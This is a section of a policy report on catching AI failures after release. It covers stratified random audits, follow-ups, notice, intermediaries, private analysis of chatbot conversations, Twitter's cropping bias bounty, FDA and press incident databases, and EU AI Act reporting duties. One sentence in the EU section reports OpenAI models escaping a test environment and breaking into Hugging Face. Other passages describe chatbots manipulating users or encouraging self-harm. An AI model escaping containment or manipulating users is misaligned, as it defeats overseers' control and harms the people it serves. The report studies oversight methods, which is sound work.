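Suppose the hospital uses its call-sorting program only for the groups on which it passed the test, and sends everyone else's calls straight to a nurse. The program could still begin to fail some callers, for example after the vendor updates it. Some groups complain less than others, so the hospital has to run some checks without waiting for a complaint.

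### Auditing outcomes at random

A random audit can find errors that nobody has noticed, because the hospital picks calls by lottery and finds out whether the program handled each one correctly.

A simple random sample would include few calls from small groups. If the line gets 20,000 calls a month and 1 per cent come from people with a Somali accent, a sample of 500 would include about five of their calls. The hospital could instead check 100 of the group's 200 calls and 400 of the others. Suppose it finds 10 errors among the group's calls and 8 among the rest. The group's error rate is then 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for everyone else.

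Adding up the errors would give an overall rate of 18 in 500, or 3.6 per cent. This is too high because the group makes up a fifth of the audit but only 1 per cent of the calls. To correct for the extra sampling, the hospital weights each rate by the group's share of real calls:

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08 per cent.

Researchers did something similar when they compared oximeter readings with blood samples, but only for patients whose doctors had already chosen to test their blood. Choosing patients by lottery would avoid that selection, but drawing arterial blood hurts, so patients would have to consent.

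Auditors also need to know how many people from each group a system has processed. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live face recognition produced 10 false alerts from 3.1 million images, according to The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025). Eight of the 10 people were Black or from another ethnic minority. The force pointed out that this is an error rate of about one in 300,000. Neither figure gives the error rate for any group, which depends on how many of the scanned faces belonged to that group.

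### Following up people who leave or get turned away

An audit of current customers misses people who have given up on the product. A company can still compare how quickly each group leaves without contacting them. To find out why they left, it has to ask, and many won't answer. Suppose it phones 200 former users who speak a particular dialect. Sixty answer, and 30 of them blame recognition errors. The true share among all 200 could be from 15 to 85 per cent, depending on why the other 140 left. Paying people to reply would probably narrow that range more cheaply than phoning a larger sample.

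Refusals are easier to follow up because a record of each one may exist. If a fifth of the people turned away by ration shops are entitled to food, a random sample of 15 refusals has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An inspector would need another way to confirm each person's identity, since an impostor will also claim to be entitled. The inspector should also work separately from the officials who punish fraud, or people may refuse to talk.

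### Telling subjects about the system

A useful notice to the person a decision is about would name the AI system, give its conclusion and explain how to challenge it. Only 1 in 16 people arrested after a face recognition search in Miami learned that police had used the technology. Telling all of them could lead to up to 16 times as many complaints if the other obstacles to complaining stayed the same.

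Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, many organisations will have to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them, though police follow separate rules. Police have a fair reason to delay notice, because it could warn a suspect, but they could send it after making an arrest or closing the case.

Notice would help much less when an operator reviews a match and rejects it. British police would have to send well over 10,000 letters a month, many about matches that somebody dismissed in seconds. A log of rejected matches, regularly checked by an outsider, seems better for these cases. Notice also isn't enough if nobody listens to the reply. Robert Dillon, the Florida fisherman, knew about the match months before his arrest and denied it immediately. He needed someone outside the investigation to compare his face, including his scar, with the original picture.

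### Trusted intermediaries

Some people who would never contact the agency responsible for an error will tell a community centre or a legal aid lawyer about it. The intermediary can take the report in the person's own language and pass it on without naming them. This may be the only safe way for migrants to report that an immigration agency's app has misidentified them.

Intermediaries can also notice patterns across cases. A public defender with three clients whom software has wrongly matched has evidence of a pattern that no single client has. If several organisations independently report the same fault, the duplicate reports could help estimate how many faults go unreported, as duplicate reports of fallen trees did in New York.

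But an intermediary passes on only what seems worth reporting. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, rather than from a child. According to the paper, it probably undercounts harms that build up slowly, such as dependency on a chatbot, because they rarely produce a distinct event to report.

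### Analysing conversations without reading them

A chatbot company can hold records of millions of conversations, but users wouldn't want its staff to read them freely. One compromise works like this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. The software hides any group that contains too few users.
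4. Staff see a description of each remaining group and its size.

This could reveal a chatbot that manipulates a few users even if those users approve of its answers. But the third step can hide the people who need protection. Suppose the company analyses 100,000 users, 2,000 of whom get harmful encouragement, and the minimum group size is 500. Staff will see the 2,000 if they all end up in one group, but if the software divides them evenly among ten topics, such as drugs and theft, each group will have 200 users and staff will see none of them. The company could avoid this without exposing anyone by also asking for one total across all topics.

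A company's own figures can also show the scale of a problem that outsiders see only as scattered cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Six of the entries described individual cases, so most of this total presumably came from a few that combined many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Outsiders can't narrow this wide range unless companies publish more.

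### Twitter's image cropping

Ordinary users can also run their own tests. Twitter once used a program to crop large pictures for previews. It predicted where people would look first, based on eye-tracking data, and kept that part of the picture. In September 2020, users began posting pictures to test which faces the program kept. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes their suspicion that it favoured white faces.

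Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that Twitter's researchers took eight months to publish their investigation of the algorithm. They confirmed that it treated groups unequally, and Twitter began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones. But Yee, one of the researchers, called the study "pretty limited in scope" because it had reduced race to Black and white. She hoped people would get a formal way to raise concerns that her team hadn't thought of.

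In August 2021 Twitter ran a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders to find unfair behaviour in a system, and published the results in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. The winner showed that Twitter's image-cropping program favoured slim, young, feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it often cropped out people with white hair, and another entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script. Entrants also identified possible harms to veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities, none of whom Twitter's own study had covered.

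*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* also tested the worry that Twitter's program cropped pictures of women to focus on their bodies. It found that this often happened with full-length photographs taken in front of logo-covered backdrops, and more often with Twitter's program than with the two others tested.

Outsiders were good at finding groups that Twitter had missed. They were less useful for estimating how often errors happened, because someone looking for a fault will choose pictures likely to show it. The company also found it hard to write a scoring system that could compare such different harms.

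The conditions were also unusually favourable. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objects that the cropping program was relatively unimportant, and that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. Nobody can test a police search program this way without access to it. Twitter could also easily stop cropping pictures, while a welfare office can't just stop checking identities.

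### The FDA's adverse-event database

Hospitals and manufacturers in the United States must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE, which also accepts voluntary reports from patients and clinicians. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Of these, 594 fell into two product categories, chiefly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter.

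Those two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. They may have more users, or manufacturers that take reporting more seriously. We can't tell which explanation is right from the database because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

It also leaves out much of what an investigator would need. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, and the date was missing from 32 per cent. Reports on other devices had fewer gaps. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to get more information. In one report about the glucose meter, the company noted that the user had refused to help it investigate.

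Bias against a group is hard to report mainly because every report must count as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Babic and colleagues point out that a device can work well on average while being biased against a racial group, and the usual idea of a malfunction doesn't cover this. An oximeter that reads three points too high for every Black patient seems to be working normally each time, so a nurse would have no reason to report it.

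Outsiders also could not easily search the reports for such a pattern. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that the downloadable files gave the number of patients affected but no personal data. Recording race would help, but the FDA would still need to know how many patients of each race had used the device.

### Incidents that reach the press

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI, but it relies on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that nearly all the database's articles are in English and that the database reflects some harmed groups more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that such databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

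The database's entry on British police face searches, for example, contains two newspaper articles, one from the Telegraph and one from The Guardian, *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). Both appeared after the Home Office published the test results in December 2025. Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, but no one could have learned about it from the database before the results were published.

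Press coverage may also decline as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the database is probably already missing more incidents for this reason, even though public interest in AI pushes the count up. A drop in recorded incidents could therefore reflect safer systems or less reporting. The database is still useful for learning how a failure happened, since articles can contain details that official forms don't cover.

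### The EU's monitoring and reporting duties

Two articles of the EU AI Act deal directly with failures of high-risk systems after release. These systems include many used in policing, public benefits and medicine.

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life. This is promising because it doesn't depend on complaints. But the article doesn't mention results by group, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note that the Act specifies no method of analysis. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data from police forces, so a vendor might never see the records that would reveal wrong matches.

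Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

| Type of incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
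| A widespread breach of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The deadlines start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never learns of an error never has to report it. Losing a benefit because of discrimination might count as a serious incident, but a slightly garbled patient transcript probably doesn't. For medical devices, the article requires providers to report only fundamental-rights breaches, since device law has its own reporting rules.

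Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they cover few systems so far because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on sale by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep an unchanged older system outside the rules indefinitely.

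The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission issued *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) in September 2025, more than seven weeks after the final guidance was due. The draft describes incident reports as an early warning system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans under Article 72. If the template required error rates by group, it would fill the biggest gap in that article.

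Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company could easily miss a less conspicuous failure, such as a chatbot giving harmful encouragement to 2 per cent of its users.

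Reporting requirements are even narrower outside Europe. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found that California's law and New York's, which starts in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most extreme harms. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents. The European reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

### Who has to answer, and who can stop the system

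A feedback channel needs someone who must respond by a fixed date and someone who can suspend the system. Operators of the British police database could complain to the body that set its threshold, but the people in the photographs had nobody outside the police who could overrule the decision.

The EU rules give regulators some authority to act. A national regulator must act within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident. The AI Office can investigate complaints from the public about certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can order repairs or take a system off the market. But when a national regulator asks the office to look into one of these systems, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will use its powers, which is a long time for someone who has lost a benefit.

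The hospital could act faster by agreeing on a rule before release. It might suspend the program for a group if the lower end of the confidence interval for the group's error rate rises above 10 per cent, and send the group's calls to a nurse until the vendor has fixed the problem. An audit that found 20 errors in 100 calls would trigger a suspension, because the interval would be 13 to 29 per cent. The earlier result of 10 errors in 100 would not. But with an upper end of 18 per cent, the group would no longer pass the release test, so the hospital should check more calls.

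The rule will sometimes suspend a program that meets the limit. With ten groups and monthly audits, this would happen up to about three times a year if every group's true rate were exactly 10 per cent, and far less often if the rates were well below that. Suspending the program for one group at a time limits the harm from a false alarm.

### Costs, false reports and privacy

If checking a call costs £20, auditing 500 calls a month costs £10,000 a month. The hospital could save money by auditing every three months and after each update, but it would then take longer to notice a gradual decline.

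Complaint channels attract false reports as well as genuine ones, since a guilty suspect has a reason to contest a correct match. If only 5 of every 100 contested matches are wrong and each independent review costs £50, finding a wrong match costs £1,000 on average, which seems cheap compared with a wrongful arrest. Organised groups could also flood a channel with complaints, so an organisation should treat a surge as a reason to run an audit, not as a measure of the error rate.

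Audits by group require sensitive data. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. A 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. People may still distrust an agency that asks about their ethnicity, especially if it can also punish them.

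The people a system already fails shouldn't have to do most of the reporting. Twitter said it wanted to reward people who had done this kind of work for free, but its prizes totalled $7,000 among five winners. Random audits are fairer in this respect because the organisation does most of the work.

### Which channels would have caught which failures

The table below gives judgements about five failures, not trial results. The authorities already knew that the British search software was biased, so for police matches the judgement is about whether a channel would have shown whom the wrong matches harmed.

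| Channel | Oximeters | Dialect transcription | Ration refusals | Police matches | Manipulation of a few users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit, with extra sampling of small groups | Yes: blood samples show less oxygen than the readings | Yes: human transcripts show more errors for one dialect | Yes, if it includes refusals: some people turned away were entitled | Yes: a log shows who appears in wrong matches | Perhaps: reviewers see harmful advice, if the sample includes these users |
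| Follow-up of people who leave or get turned away | No: patients don't choose the device | Yes: speakers of one dialect leave sooner | Yes: people prove their identity another way | Partly: people whom police question and release describe what happened | Unlikely: these users are satisfied and stay |
| Notice and a route to contest | No: patients can't feel the error | Partly: patients correct their notes | Partly: people know of the refusal but may not know how to challenge it | Yes for arrests: people produce alibis. No for matches that operators reject | No: users already know they are talking to a chatbot |
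| Trusted intermediaries | Unlikely: nobody notices a single wrong reading | Partly: community groups hear the same complaint repeatedly | Yes: local groups collect cases of hungry people with valid papers | Partly: defence lawyers see several bad matches | Partly: relatives or therapists notice a change |
| Private analysis of conversations | Doesn't apply | Partly, for voice assistants: users keep repeating commands | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Yes: summaries show harmful encouragement, unless the groups are too small to appear |
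| User audits and bounties | Unlikely: testers need blood samples | Yes: volunteers read the same text and compare transcripts | Partly: volunteers with valid papers try to collect rations | Only if police give testers access | Partly: testers pose as vulnerable users |
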